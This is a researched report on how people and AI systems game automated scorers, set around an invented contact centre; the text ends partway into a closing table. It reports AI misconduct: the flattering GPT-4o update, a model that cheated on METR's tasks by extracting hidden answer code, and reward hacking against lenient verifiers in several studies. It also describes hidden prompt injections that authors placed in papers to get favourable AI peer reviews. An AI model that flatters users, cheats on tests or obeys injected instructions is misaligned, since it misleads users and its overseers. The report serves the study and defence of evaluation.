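OpenAI tuned an AI system to a score in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its models on several reward signals at once, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. It called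 this an early assessment and did not quantify each change's contribution.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery that could block a release, and it relied on the evaluations and user tests instead. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

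The trial with users was unlikely to catch this fault, because OpenAI's trials also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. The contact centre would have the same problem if it tuned its chatbot to the survey customers fill in after a chat, then used that survey to judge whether the chatbot had improved. A customer can leave happy because the chatbot promised that the broadband would be back in an hour, whether or not that was true.

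The tendency was harder to remove than the update. Fortune (2025) reported that experts believed fully solving the problem would take more substantial changes in how companies develop and train their models.

### How to count the cheating

When a system games a test, someone has to decide how to treat the results, and that decision can matter more than the system's ability. METR (2026) faced this problem in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its 50% time horizon, which is not an AI-generated score. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this horizon as the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

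METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
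| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

None of the three is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every attempt as a failure can make it look too weak. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out sounds like a fair compromise, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that tell METR most about a strong model, which is why that interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. From other test results and the general trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.)

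The contact-centre manager faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose she finds that an adviser persuaded customers to open second chats, which make up 40 of his 200 conversations. All 40 passed, as did 120 of the other 160. If she counts the second chats as passes, his rate is 80% and he gets the bonus. If she leaves them out, it is 75%, and if she counts them as failures, it is 60%.

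## How do people change their work when an AI scores it?

The adviser who persuaded customers to open second chats was gaming the score. Other advisers might learn from the same scores, adopt a style they think the AI scores highly, or avoid difficult customers. Field studies have measured real improvement and experiments have measured changes of style, but there is very little evidence on whether people choose easier work. Accounts of workers deceiving productivity trackers are mostly anecdotal or come from companies with something to sell.

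### Coaching that improved the work

The closest real counterpart to the invented contact centre is the call centre of a large European financial company. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) follows 147 of its agents through about 188,000 calls between February and December 2023. Most of the agents already had regular one-to-one training, for which a trainer picked three recent calls to discuss. Trainers and agents both complained that these calls were often unrepresentative.

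The company then gave the trainers an AI tool that analysed every call. It was an older kind of system than a large language model, and it sorted calls into categories the company had defined. It labelled the topic, picked out filler words and hedges such as "maybe", and recorded how long the agent spent talking, silent or away while the customer was on hold. The trainers decided what to pass on to the agents, who never had direct access to the data.

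Trainers for two teams began using the tool in May and trainers for two more in July, while a fifth team served as a comparison. Calls became about 60 seconds (9%) shorter. The reduction was 17% for newer agents, who put customers on hold less, and 7% for experienced ones, who mainly spoke more concisely.

Handling time was the company's most important KPI, but shorter calls alone don't show that agents did better work, because an agent can shorten a call by getting rid of the customer. Customer satisfaction rose slightly, which suggests that agents weren't just rushing people, although the increase was only marginally significant. The company didn't track a resolution rate because agents eventually resolve virtually every query, so it is unclear whether more customers had to call back. With only five teams, some other change in one of them could also have affected the results, but the effect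 was similar for the May and July groups, which makes a coincidence less likely.

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that separated the effect of AI feedback's content from the effect of being told its source. For a month, 265 new debt collectors at a financial services company each made 100 calls a day and received a daily email that listed mistakes in the previous day's calls and suggested better wording. An AI system produced the feedback for about half of them, and managers produced it for the rest. The company also randomly varied whether the email named the AI or a manager as its source, so about half the employees received false information about the source. The table shows average daily collections per employee, in local currency.

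| Who produced the feedback | Staff believed it was AI | Staff believed it was a manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Manager | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Feedback from the AI raised collections by 12.9% on average, whatever the email said about its source. The AI listed about 24 mistakes per email, while the managers listed 11, although both assessed five calls per employee per day. Naming the AI as the source lowered collections by 5.4%. In a survey, staff who believed that an AI had assessed them trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI.

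An employer that is honest with its staff, as European law will soon require, would have to compare the top-left figure with the bottom-right one, which gives a gain of 6.9%. This is still strong evidence of real improvement, because the amount collected is measured independently of the AI's scores. It doesn't measure how the customers fared.

Neither study tied pay to the AI's assessments. The debt collectors' feedback was for training only, and a separate department decided on promotions and dismissals. The results therefore support the invented contact centre's first use of its scorer, picking out conversations for coaching, but they don't show what would happen after the manager adds a bonus.

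Claims from companies that sell advice or software deserve less weight. McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* estimates that largely automated checking of conversations could be more than 90% accurate, compared with 70% to 80% for manual scoring, and could cut costs by more than half. The estimate comes from McKinsey's own early projects. Even if it is right, more accurate scoring doesn't by itself mean customers get better service.

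### Performing for an imagined scorer

People often change their behaviour to match what they think an AI will score highly. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about job and college applications. People who believed an AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor.

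In one study, participants rated on a seven-point scale how analytically they approached tasks. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a person to assess them and 5.85 when they expected an AI to. They presented themselves as more analytical to both assessors, but the increase was more than twice as large for the AI.

In another study, 1,789 people's answers determined whether they could join a pool of paid research participants. They ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they all come first and 26 if they all come last. The median total was 18, the midpoint, for people who expected a human assessor and 16 for those who expected an algorithm. The difference is small, about the same as moving one analytical attribute up two places.

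Small shifts can still change who gets a job. If an employer set an example threshold of above 6 on the seven-point scale, 27% of participants would have qualified only when they expected an AI to assess them. That figure probably overstates the effect, because participants gave their two answers days apart and some would have changed theirs anyway.

Goergen and colleagues found that people described themselves as more analytical when an AI assessed them, and traced this to a belief that AI values analysis over feeling. Participants who were asked to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong described themselves about as analytically as those assessed by a human. Another group was told that an AI would make the first assessment and a person the final decision. Their median fell between those of the AI-only and human-only groups, so human involvement weakened the effect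 but didn't remove it.

The effect also appeared among 278 freelancers who applied through Upwork for event-planning work. Those who expected an AI assessor rated themselves 4.41 on a scale from intuitive to analytical, compared with 4.02 for those who expected a recruiter. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers couldn't fully randomise who saw which advertisement.

An adviser in the contact centre might similarly drop a sympathetic remark because she assumes the AI scores only procedure, even if the rubric rewards sympathy. Another drawback of keeping the criteria secret is therefore that honest staff will adapt their work to criteria the AI doesn't use.

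### Longer captions, less time

Wrong guesses may also explain some of what Almog, Lippman and Martin found in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026). They paid 208 online workers to caption 20 photographs, with a $1 bonus for each caption in the top 30%. The workers knew their captions would be judged on interest, effort and accuracy. About half expected ChatGPT to be the judge, and the others expected a human graduate.

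| | Expected ChatGPT | Expected a human |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 251 | 229 |
| Average time per caption (seconds) | 85 | 94 |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average mark from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average mark from humans (out of 9) | 4.97 + 0.10 = 5.07 | 4.97 |

ChatGPT gave lower marks to people who expected it to grade their captions. Human graders slightly preferred that group's captions because they were longer and more often contained pasted text, both of which the humans liked. Among captions of equal length, both ChatGPT and the human graders gave that group lower marks.

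Almog and colleagues conclude that AI assessment causes a hidden loss of quality. That conclusion depends on comparing captions of equal length, but workers wrote more because they expected an AI judge. An employer receives the whole caption, and human raters scored whole captions no lower when workers expected an AI judge. The doubling in pasted text also comes from few people. Only 26 of the 208 workers pasted text into nearly every caption, and the gap between the groups amounts to about ten extra people doing so.

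Workers who expected a human grader said a high mark would make them happier than workers who expected an AI did (4.41 versus 4.09 on a five-point scale). Pride in a human's approval could be one reason they wrote more carefully. But AI grading cost $11.67, while three graduate students charged $6,480 in total and took an average of 54 hours each, so many employers will accept somewhat less careful writing.

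### Résumés in the scorer's own style

Job applicants may get a higher score from an AI if they use the same model to write their application. Researchers call a model's tendency to favour its own writing self-preference. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested for it using 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. They had several language models write new versions of each résumé, then had the models compare the versions.

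Even after controlling for the quality of the content, the major models had a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own versions of résumés over human-written ones. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. If 10 in 100 human-written résumés were shortlisted, about 12 to 16 in 100 of the model's versions would be. The advantage was largest in business fields such as accounting and sales. No employers took part, and real recruiters may read the résumés that reach them more critically.

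An applicant therefore has a reason to let an AI rewrite her résumé, even if her own version is just as good. Finding out which model the employer uses, and using the same one, would help less consistently. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred résumés it had written to those written by Llama 3.3, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for its own over those of other models. If every applicant has an AI rewrite her résumé, nobody gains an advantage and the employer receives résumés that sound alike.

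The best strategy also depends on who reads the application. Almog and colleagues cite a study in which people evaluating applications to a charity marked down cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT, even though no one had told them to. An applicant who tailors her letter to an AI screener may therefore put off the person who reads it next.

Employers can fairly easily reduce AI models' preference for AI-written résumés over human ones, though much of it remains. Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore where a résumé came from and judge only its substance. They also tried a majority vote that included smaller models, which are worse at recognising their own writing. These measures reduced the preference by 17% to 63%.

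It is sometimes hard to tell whether a change of style is gaming. In *Review Arcade* (2026), a language model repeatedly reviewed and rewrote research papers, with instructions not to change their content profoundly. After ten rounds, the papers' scores from AI reviewers had risen by a statistically significant amount. Clearer writing helps readers, but reviewers are also supposed to judge the research, which had hardly changed. *Review Arcade* leaves open whether the rise reflects improvement or gaming.

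### Avoiding the difficult customers

An adviser can raise her score by choosing easier work, such as by transferring disputed bills to a colleague, without writing anything misleading. At the earlier pass rates of 90% for password resets and 60% for disputed bills, an adviser who handles 100 of each gets 150 passes and misses the bonus. She would earn it if she swapped 34 of the disputes for resets.

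The effort model described earlier predicts this kind of behaviour, but there is little direct evidence that AI scoring causes it. The two call-centre studies couldn't have detected it, because both companies allocated calls at random and staff couldn't choose which ones to take. Random allocation is also a fairly cheap way to prevent it.

The closest evidence comes from exploratory questions in one of the studies by Goergen and colleagues. People who expected an AI assessor described themselves as less creative, less willing to take risks and less inclined to invest effort than those who expected a human, and they put less emphasis on ethical and social considerations. Someone who worked that way might well choose safer tasks, but the participants only described themselves, and the researchers didn't observe which tasks they would choose.

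### Looking busy

Some workers try to distort the measurement itself. The August 2026 Hindustan Times column mentioned earlier collects advice from people who sell monitoring systems and people who game them. Besides filling in their calendars, some workers use programs or devices that move the mouse while they are away from their desks. Security software increasingly blocks the programs, so some prefer a mechanical dock that moves the mouse without any installed software.

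The columnist also warns workers that logging 90% of the day as work could look suspicious. The head of Insightful, which makes tracking software, says companies typically want staff to spend 60% to 80% of the day on work. A worker who follows this advice would aim for an ordinary score, so a manager who investigates only extreme scores wouldn't notice her.

Companies that measure how much their staff use AI have created another target for staff to game. In a survey of 1,000 American workers by Visier, which sells software for analysing work habits, 48% admitted exaggerating their use of AI. A columnist says this tactic is already out of date because employers have begun to worry about the cost of heavy use.

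The column is weak evidence because it relies on anecdotes, a vendor's survey, and claims from a tracking company and a seller of mouse-moving devices. It shows that some people game trackers, but not how many, or whether the people gaming them get less done. Many of the measures, such as mouse movement, also don't involve an AI judging the quality of the work.

There is also little evidence that employee monitoring has benefits, according to Scientific American, even though the worldwide market for the technology is likely to exceed $4 billion in 2026. The magazine cites a 2022 New York Times investigation, which found that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States tracked the productivity of individual workers.

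### From nonsense essays to stock phrases

Students have long had the chance to game automatic marking. In the 2010s Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, submitted computer-generated nonsense to essay-marking engines and got high marks. The engines measured length and vocabulary, and nonsense can easily score well on both.

In other tests of older systems, repeating whole paragraphs could raise a score, as could phrases such as "on the other hand". Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tried similar tricks on a scorer built with GPT-5 models. The scorer uses language models to identify relevant features in short answers about workplace and student dilemmas, then a statistical formula to turn those features into a mark from 1 to 5. The researchers added different kinds of text to each of 545 real answers.

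| Text added to the answer | Average mark |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| A second copy of the whole answer | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill that the question tests | 3.09 |
| A summary of the dilemma | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence promising a respectful, non-judgmental approach | 3.28 |

Padding an answer didn't raise its score, and repetition lowered it. In an earlier test that Walsh and Ivan cite, repeating an answer had raised scores from a different kind of system by 0.93 points on a 1-to-6 scale. The newer scorer also heavily penalised answers to the wrong question. It mostly ignored spelling mistakes, as its designers intended, because the test isn't meant to measure writing skill.

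The results are encouraging, but both researchers work for Acuity Insights, which developed the scorer. The stock sentence also raised the average mark by 0.17 points. That would make little difference to most answers, but it could lift a borderline one above a cut-off. Walsh and Ivan didn't test several such sentences together. "Glad that's sorted!" is the same kind of phrase in the contact centre.

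Other AI markers have performed worse. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) describes a competition in which AI markers rated answers to questions that the organisers had turned into nonsense by shuffling or replacing words. The average rating from the organisers' own baseline marker fell only from 65 to 49. Some of the answers may have deserved credit for recognising that the question made no sense, but the organisers doubted that this explained the whole result.

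An AI grader can also be very accurate on honest work but easy to fool. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) tested a grader that decides whether a short answer is correct. On real answers it scored 0.98 out of 1 on F1, which penalises both rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones. The researchers then simulated three ways of gaming it. The grader should have rejected all the resulting answers, but it accepted 6.1%, 18.9% and 43.5% of them, depending on the method.

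The most successful trick was to list as many plausible answers as possible. A student with partial knowledge could do this without knowing how the grader worked. The researchers therefore added examples of gaming to the grader's training data. A calibration sample from before the gaming began wouldn't have revealed the weakness, because it would have contained almost no such answers.

A fluent essay can also earn a high mark despite harmful content. *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?* (2026) found that existing essay scorers and language models often gave harmful essays higher marks than legitimate argumentative ones. Language models wrote the harmful essays for the test, so the study shows a weakness in the scorers but doesn't show what students submit.

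### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

The most direct way to deceive an AI scorer is to put instructions for it in the work, which security researchers call prompt injection. A language model processes its own instructions and the work as one text, so it may follow a sentence in the work as if it were part of those instructions.

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers they posted online. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examined 18 such manuscripts. Some of the instructions asked only for a positive review, while the most elaborate supplied a framework for evaluating the paper. Some researchers may have copied the instructions without thinking, and others may have deliberately tried to manipulate the review. There could be more than 18 such papers, because authors can insert an instruction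 for the review and remove it before publication. The count doesn't show how often the instructions worked.

One defence was that the instructions were traps for reviewers who had improperly handed their work to an AI. *Hidden Prompts* rejects this because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. Someone who only wanted to catch these reviewers could have told the AI to include a harmless odd word in the review instead of praise.

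That month, the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning responded that hiding a prompt in a paper to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct. The conference banned reviewers from using AI to write reviews, but the organisers said that this didn't excuse the authors, just as a ban on accepting bribes doesn't excuse the person who offers one. Publishers differ on whether reviewers may use AI. Elsevier bans it altogether, whereas Springer Nature permits limited use if the reviewer discloses it.

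The contact centre's scorer may be open to the same trick, because it reads whatever advisers and customers type. A supervisor who opened the conversation would immediately spot a line addressed to the scorer, but with 10,000 conversations a month, she will probably never open that one.

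## How can an organisation use the score without being misled?

The contact centre manager has now paid the bonus for three months. In that time, the dashboard score has risen from 66% to 76.7%, but the share of conversations that advisers handle well has risen only from 60% to 62%. Most of the rise in the score comes from advisers learning to type phrases such as "Glad that's sorted!" whether or not the broadband works. The AI scorer still passes 90% of good conversations, but its specificity has fallen from 0.7 to 0.45, so it now passes 55% of bad ones instead of 30%.

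| Out of 10,000 conversations | Before the bonus | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good conversations | 6,000 | 6,200 |
| Good conversations passed | 5,400 | 5,580 |
| Bad conversations passed | 1,200 | 2,090 |
| Reported pass rate | 66% | 76.7% |
| Pass rate corrected with the old error rates | 60% | 77.8% |

Bad conversations account for 890 of the 1,070 extra passes. The last row shows that a manager who corrects the score can end up further from the truth than one who doesn't. If she applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with the error rates she measured before the bonus, she gets (0.767 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 77.8% and reports an improvement of nearly 18 points. The formula assumes that the scorer's error rates have not changed.

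### A fresh sample of 200

To find out what happened, she needs an audit sample, which is a fresh random sample of scored conversations that the supervisor grades without seeing the score. Suppose the supervisor grades 200 and passes 124. The estimated pass rate is then 62%, plus or minus 7 points. Detecting a two-point improvement in service would take several thousand grades, but 200 are enough to rule out a true pass rate of 78%.

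The 76 conversations that the supervisor failed are more revealing, because the scorer passed 42 of them, compared with 24 of 80 before the bonus. Specificity has fallen by about 25 points, with an interval from 10 to 40, which chance can't easily explain. If the scorer still gives the archived conversations the same marks, the supplier hasn't changed the model, and the most likely cause is a change in what advisers write.

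The scorer's verdicts have also become weaker evidence, as the r² between them and the supervisor's grades drops from about 0.385 to 0.16. That is below 0.2, the level at which Arawjo's simulations suggest a scorer isn't worth using. An organisation that ties payment to a score therefore has to measure the scorer's error rates again after the payments start, and whenever it changes their size or rules.

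An audit of 200 conversations takes 50 hours a month, as much as the centre's old manual checks. Four conversations from each adviser are too few to estimate anyone's pass rate, but they give the supervisor a fair chance of catching heavy gaming. If an adviser fakes 40 of his 200 conversations, there is a 59% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. The supervisor still has to recognise it, and because she reads the same transcript as the scorer, a cheerful ending may fool her too. For part of the sample, she should therefore test the line or ring the customer.

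Audit grades can also be used to correct an AI system's training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on training models against automatic checks, derives conditions under which audited answers can be used to reduce gaming while raising correctness. Both effects appeared in contextual bandits, a test setting much simpler than a working chatbot, in which a program makes one choice at a time and receives a reward.

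### Deciding whether old grades still apply

Expert labels are expensive, so managers will want to reuse old ones. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a rule for when they can. Experts first label a small share of the work, and software fits a curve that converts each AI score into an expected expert label. The curve never falls as the score rises, and it can allow for the length of an answer. Whenever the system, the month or the group of customers changes, experts label another 50 to 200 items. If the curve predicts these new labels correctly on average, the organisation keeps it. Otherwise, the organisation fits a new curve or stops reporting an absolute level of quality.

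The test used 4,961 requests from Chatbot Arena and five chatbots, one of which gave deliberately bad answers. GPT-4.1-nano supplied the scores, and GPT-5, at about 16 times the price, supplied the reference labels. A curve fitted to one chatbot's answers also worked for three of the others, but it overstated the quality of the deliberately bad one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

With labels for 5% of the answers, the method ranked 99% of pairs of chatbots correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything, excluding the cost of the audits. Across all sample sizes, it ranked 94% of pairs correctly, compared with 91% for uncorrected scores, so the gain for ranking was small. The gain was much larger for score levels, where calibration reduced the typical error by 72%. Ordinary 95% intervals around the raw scores did not contain the true value in any of 50 repetitions.

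Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with Rogan–Gladen on pairs of answers. Their method's intervals were about a ninth as wide as Rogan–Gladen's. But when the labelled sample had a different mix of verdicts from the rest of the data, their method's estimates were off by as much as 14 points, while Rogan–Gladen's stayed within one point.

The main reservation is that the reference labels came from GPT-5, not from people. Another is that a chatbot that gives bad answers on purpose is easier to catch than 50 advisers who have learned which phrases pass.

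The contact centre shows how the rule could miss them. Before the bonus, 82% of passed conversations and 18% of failed ones were good. If the manager applies these shares to the new pass rate, she expects 66.9% of conversations to be good, which is 4.9 points too high. But an audit of 200 conversations measures that gap only to within about 6 points either way, so she would get a clear warning about one time in three.

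She would do better to look only at the passed conversations, where the share of good ones has fallen from 82% to 73%. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking each score band separately because errors in one band can cancel out those in another. Comparing specificity before and after, as in the audit above, is even more sensitive.

### Hidden cases and impossible ones

When an engineer tunes a chatbot overnight, the first danger is that the chatbot learns only the test cases. The usual safeguard is a frozen holdout, a fixed set of cases withheld from the optimiser. In the loops that Wahi ran, software divided the cases once, with the same share of passes and failures in each part. After each round, it checked only the overall pass rate on the hidden cases. It issued a warning if the pass rate rose on the training cases but not on the hidden ones.

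The gains of 11.1 and 10.5 points described above came from the 100-case suite, which had a holdout of 19 hidden cases. The smaller holdouts had only four to eight cases, so a single case moved the rate by 12 to 25 points, and suites with fewer than 20 cases had no holdout. A holdout also leaves fewer cases for tuning, and a different grader must still score the hidden cases to reveal a chatbot that has only learned the original scorer's preferences.

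An impossible case guards against a different kind of cheating, because it can reveal a leak of the answers that nobody had thought of. Wahi began to plant such cases deliberately after systems passed the badly written contract case described earlier, whose expected answer was to flag a full stop as a fatal violation. No system can pass an impossible case without cheating, so a perfect score triggers an investigation before anyone trusts it. One such case per suite is enough, but a system could still escape detection by failing it on purpose and cheating on all the others.

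*ImpossibleBench* (2025) applies the idea to whole sets of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so every pass is a cheat. The researchers gathered more than 2,500 such passes and used them to test whether Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 could recognise cheating. The two models missed some of the subtler cases. In one pattern, the cheating program broke the instructions with "backward compatibility" as the justification, which is a legitimate reason in ordinary programming.

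The contact-centre manager can set traps like this for the scorer, though she shouldn't set them for her staff. She could write 50 transcripts in which the adviser uses every favoured phrase but the customer's connection is never fixed. The scorer should fail all 50. This test takes a day or two and will catch only the tricks she has thought of.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a similar test before training, measuring several imperfect checkers against generated cases with known answers. Training against an over-lenient checker then produced lower true reward than training against an exact one in every repetition, and the difference was significant in most. A second lenient checker, built differently, lowered true reward even more. If people respond in the same way, the manager should worry more about wrong passes than wrong fails once the score affects pay, because an adviser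 can learn to repeat a wrong pass.

### Checks that outrank the scorer

An adviser can type "your refund is on its way" without issuing a refund, and an AI scorer that sees only the transcript can't detect this. A fixed check is ordinary software that compares such a claim with a record, in this case the billing system's, and fails the conversation if the claim is false, even if the AI scorer passed it. Suppose checks against line tests and refund records catch 40% of the bad conversations that the scorer now passes, and never fail a good one. Wrong passes would then drop from 2,090 to 1,254, and specificity would recover from 0.45 to 0.67, close to its level before the bonus.

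Wahi also gave fixed checks a veto over changes to an AI system's instructions. Before a change took effect, software checked that it stayed within a limit of one added example and, usually, two edits, that it didn't tell the system to open files or run commands, and that it kept the output readable. If the change passed, an AI reviewer could still reject it for not making sense, but the reviewer couldn't approve a change that the software had rejected. Finally, the loop reran the tests and reversed any change that lowered the pass rate.

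In about 50 rounds across ten suites, the loop logged 13 rejections or reversals.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The change lowered the pass rate | 6 |
| The change told the system to open files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| The change replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The system passed an impossible case | 1 |

This record is less impressive than it first appears. The two rejections for too many examples seem to have happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples while the software allowed only one. It is unclear whether software or a person caught the placeholder. The six reversals relied on the pass rate, which came from an AI scorer on some suites, so the scorer's mistakes could have affected them. Wahi doesn't report a comparison without the checks, so readers can't tell how much harm the checks prevented.

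The AI reviewer wasn't enough, since it had approved all six of the changes that were later reversed. One of those changes cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. After a rejection, the optimiser could also see the reviewer's objections and try again up to three times, so a change accepted on the last attempt may be better or may only suit the reviewer.

Fixed checks need too little computing for that to be an obstacle. In the run on the 100-case suite, proposing and reviewing a change took about 15,000 tokens and running the tests took about 45 million, while the software checks needed almost no computing. None of the safeguards intervened in that run.

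Fixed checks can also be wrong, and no argument will change their results. One of Wahi's checks rejected correct answers that shortened a long clause, because it required at least 50% overlap between the words a system quoted from a contract and the words a human reviewer had marked. Three of the eleven kinds of failure in the report have no mechanical fix. In one, a system found an illegal 36-month term in a contract, but the scorer marked it wrong for not flagging a stray semicolon in the same clause. In another, the scorer failed a correct explanation because it lacked a stock phrase.

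### A second scorer, or five

A manager could have a second model score the same conversations and never use its scores to set pay. If the score tied to pay rises and the second one doesn't, she can check whether staff are gaming the first model.

Mahmoud and colleagues show why a check at the start isn't enough. Before training, about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's judgements on medical criteria gave credit wrongly. By the end, 65% of the newly gained credits were false. On HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by doctors, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini did best after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Nothing in the training score indicated that training should stop.

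A panel of three strong models is expensive to run on every criterion, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a check that needs no second scorer. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was hidden. Improvement in this measure closely followed the panel's marks (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped at roughly the same point. The check can't be used for human advisers because it relies on a model's probabilities.

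Averaging several scorers is another common defence, and it works to the extent that they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, then used every combination of five scorers to pick the best. Compared with single scorers, all five together overstated the chosen answer's quality less and picked slightly better answers. Their average still picked a correct answer for only 12 problems, compared with nine for the best single scorer, although 44 problems had a correct answer among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the five clearly beat a plain average. Results could differ on other tasks because the model answered so few of these problems correctly.

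Afrin and Shihab also proved that agreement among scorers can't reveal a mistake they share. If all five scorers overrate "Glad that's sorted!" by ten points, they agree perfectly and their average is ten points too high. The same five marks could come from a conversation that really is ten points better, so only an outside reference can distinguish the two cases.

Scorers often make the same mistakes, as the earlier evidence on juries suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten scorers provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine were worth about two. Training can exploit these shared mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against several evaluators at first improved at mathematics, but then its accuracy fell while its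 reward kept rising, as also happened with a single evaluator. The model had found patterns of false reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

Whether an AI auditor could replace the supervisor depends on how clear the cheating is. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested AI auditing on programming problems. On the unambiguous ones, GPT-5 wrongly accused one honest solution and, as far as the researchers know, missed no cheating. They expect larger programs to be harder. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and uses two models to judge whether a system has cheated. The two models agreed on 93.6% of runs. People also labelled a small set of mostly difficult cases, and where the models agreed, their verdict matched the human one in 18 of 23. The manager could reasonably use an AI auditor to choose which conversations the supervisor reads, as long as some of the sample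 stays random.

### What customers do next

Repeat calls and complaints come from customers, so an adviser can't change them by typing a phrase. Suppose 15% of customers ring back within a week after a good conversation and 50% do after a bad one. Before the bonus, the repeat-call rate is 29%. If 78% of conversations were now good, the rate would fall to about 23%, but with 62% good, it falls only to 28.3%. The centre can count repeat calls for all 10,000 conversations, which measures the rate to within a point, so the manager can see that something is wrong without asking the supervisor to grade any conversations.

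The repeat-call rate also has weaknesses. A network outage raises it however good the advisers are, and it misses customers who give up and leave instead of calling back. It arrives a week late, and its margin of error is more than six points for an adviser with 200 conversations. Complaints are rarer, so the complaint rate is even noisier.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's model supports adding such measures to the bonus, but advisers would then have a reason to game them too. The manager could include repeat calls in the bonus but leave complaints out, so that nobody can earn more by gaming the complaint figures.

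### Limiting what the score decides

In the simple effort model described earlier, halving the bonus halves both the gaming and the real improvement, so gaming still accounts for the same share of any rise in the score. A smaller bonus does reduce the money wrongly paid or withheld because of a scoring mistake, and paying for each pass can reduce it too. If the bonus is £100 at 160 passes, an adviser on 159 can earn £100 with one pasted phrase, or lose it through one wrong verdict. If the manager instead pays £1 for every pass above 100, either event changes the adviser's pay by £1. However, advisers who had already reached 160, or had no hope of reaching it, now have a small reason to game every chat.

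She could also offer the bonus to only one team at first. If she audits both teams and specificity falls only in the team with the bonus, she has good evidence that the bonus caused the fall, and she has limited any gaming to that team.

Similarly, a good score alone can't justify releasing a chatbot. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update even though some testers had doubts. A contact centre could let a senior supervisor block a release after reading 50 conversations, though some of the resulting delays will prove unnecessary.

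### Recording which scorer gave which score

The manager can compare April with January only if she knows that the same scorer produced both figures. For every score, she should store the model version, the exact instructions, the settings and the raw verdict. Before changing the scorer, she should run the old and new versions side by side on archived conversations.

Even moving an instruction can change a system's results. One system was timing out on four cases, so Wahi's optimiser added an instruction not to open files when it had no access to any. This fixed two of the cases. The other two worked only after nearly the same instruction was placed at the top of its section, with a statement that it took priority.

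Storing this information takes little work, but the supervisor has to grade part of the archive again after each important change. Keeping one version of the scorer for a long time also gives advisers longer to learn which faults it misses. The archived conversations won't show this because they took place before the advisers learned it, so the manager still needs to audit new ones.

### How much checking each use needs

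Few organisations will want to pay for every safeguard, and most uses don't require them all.

| Use | What has to be true | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Most flagged conversations are bad | The supervisor reads the flagged conversations she acts on and a few random passes |
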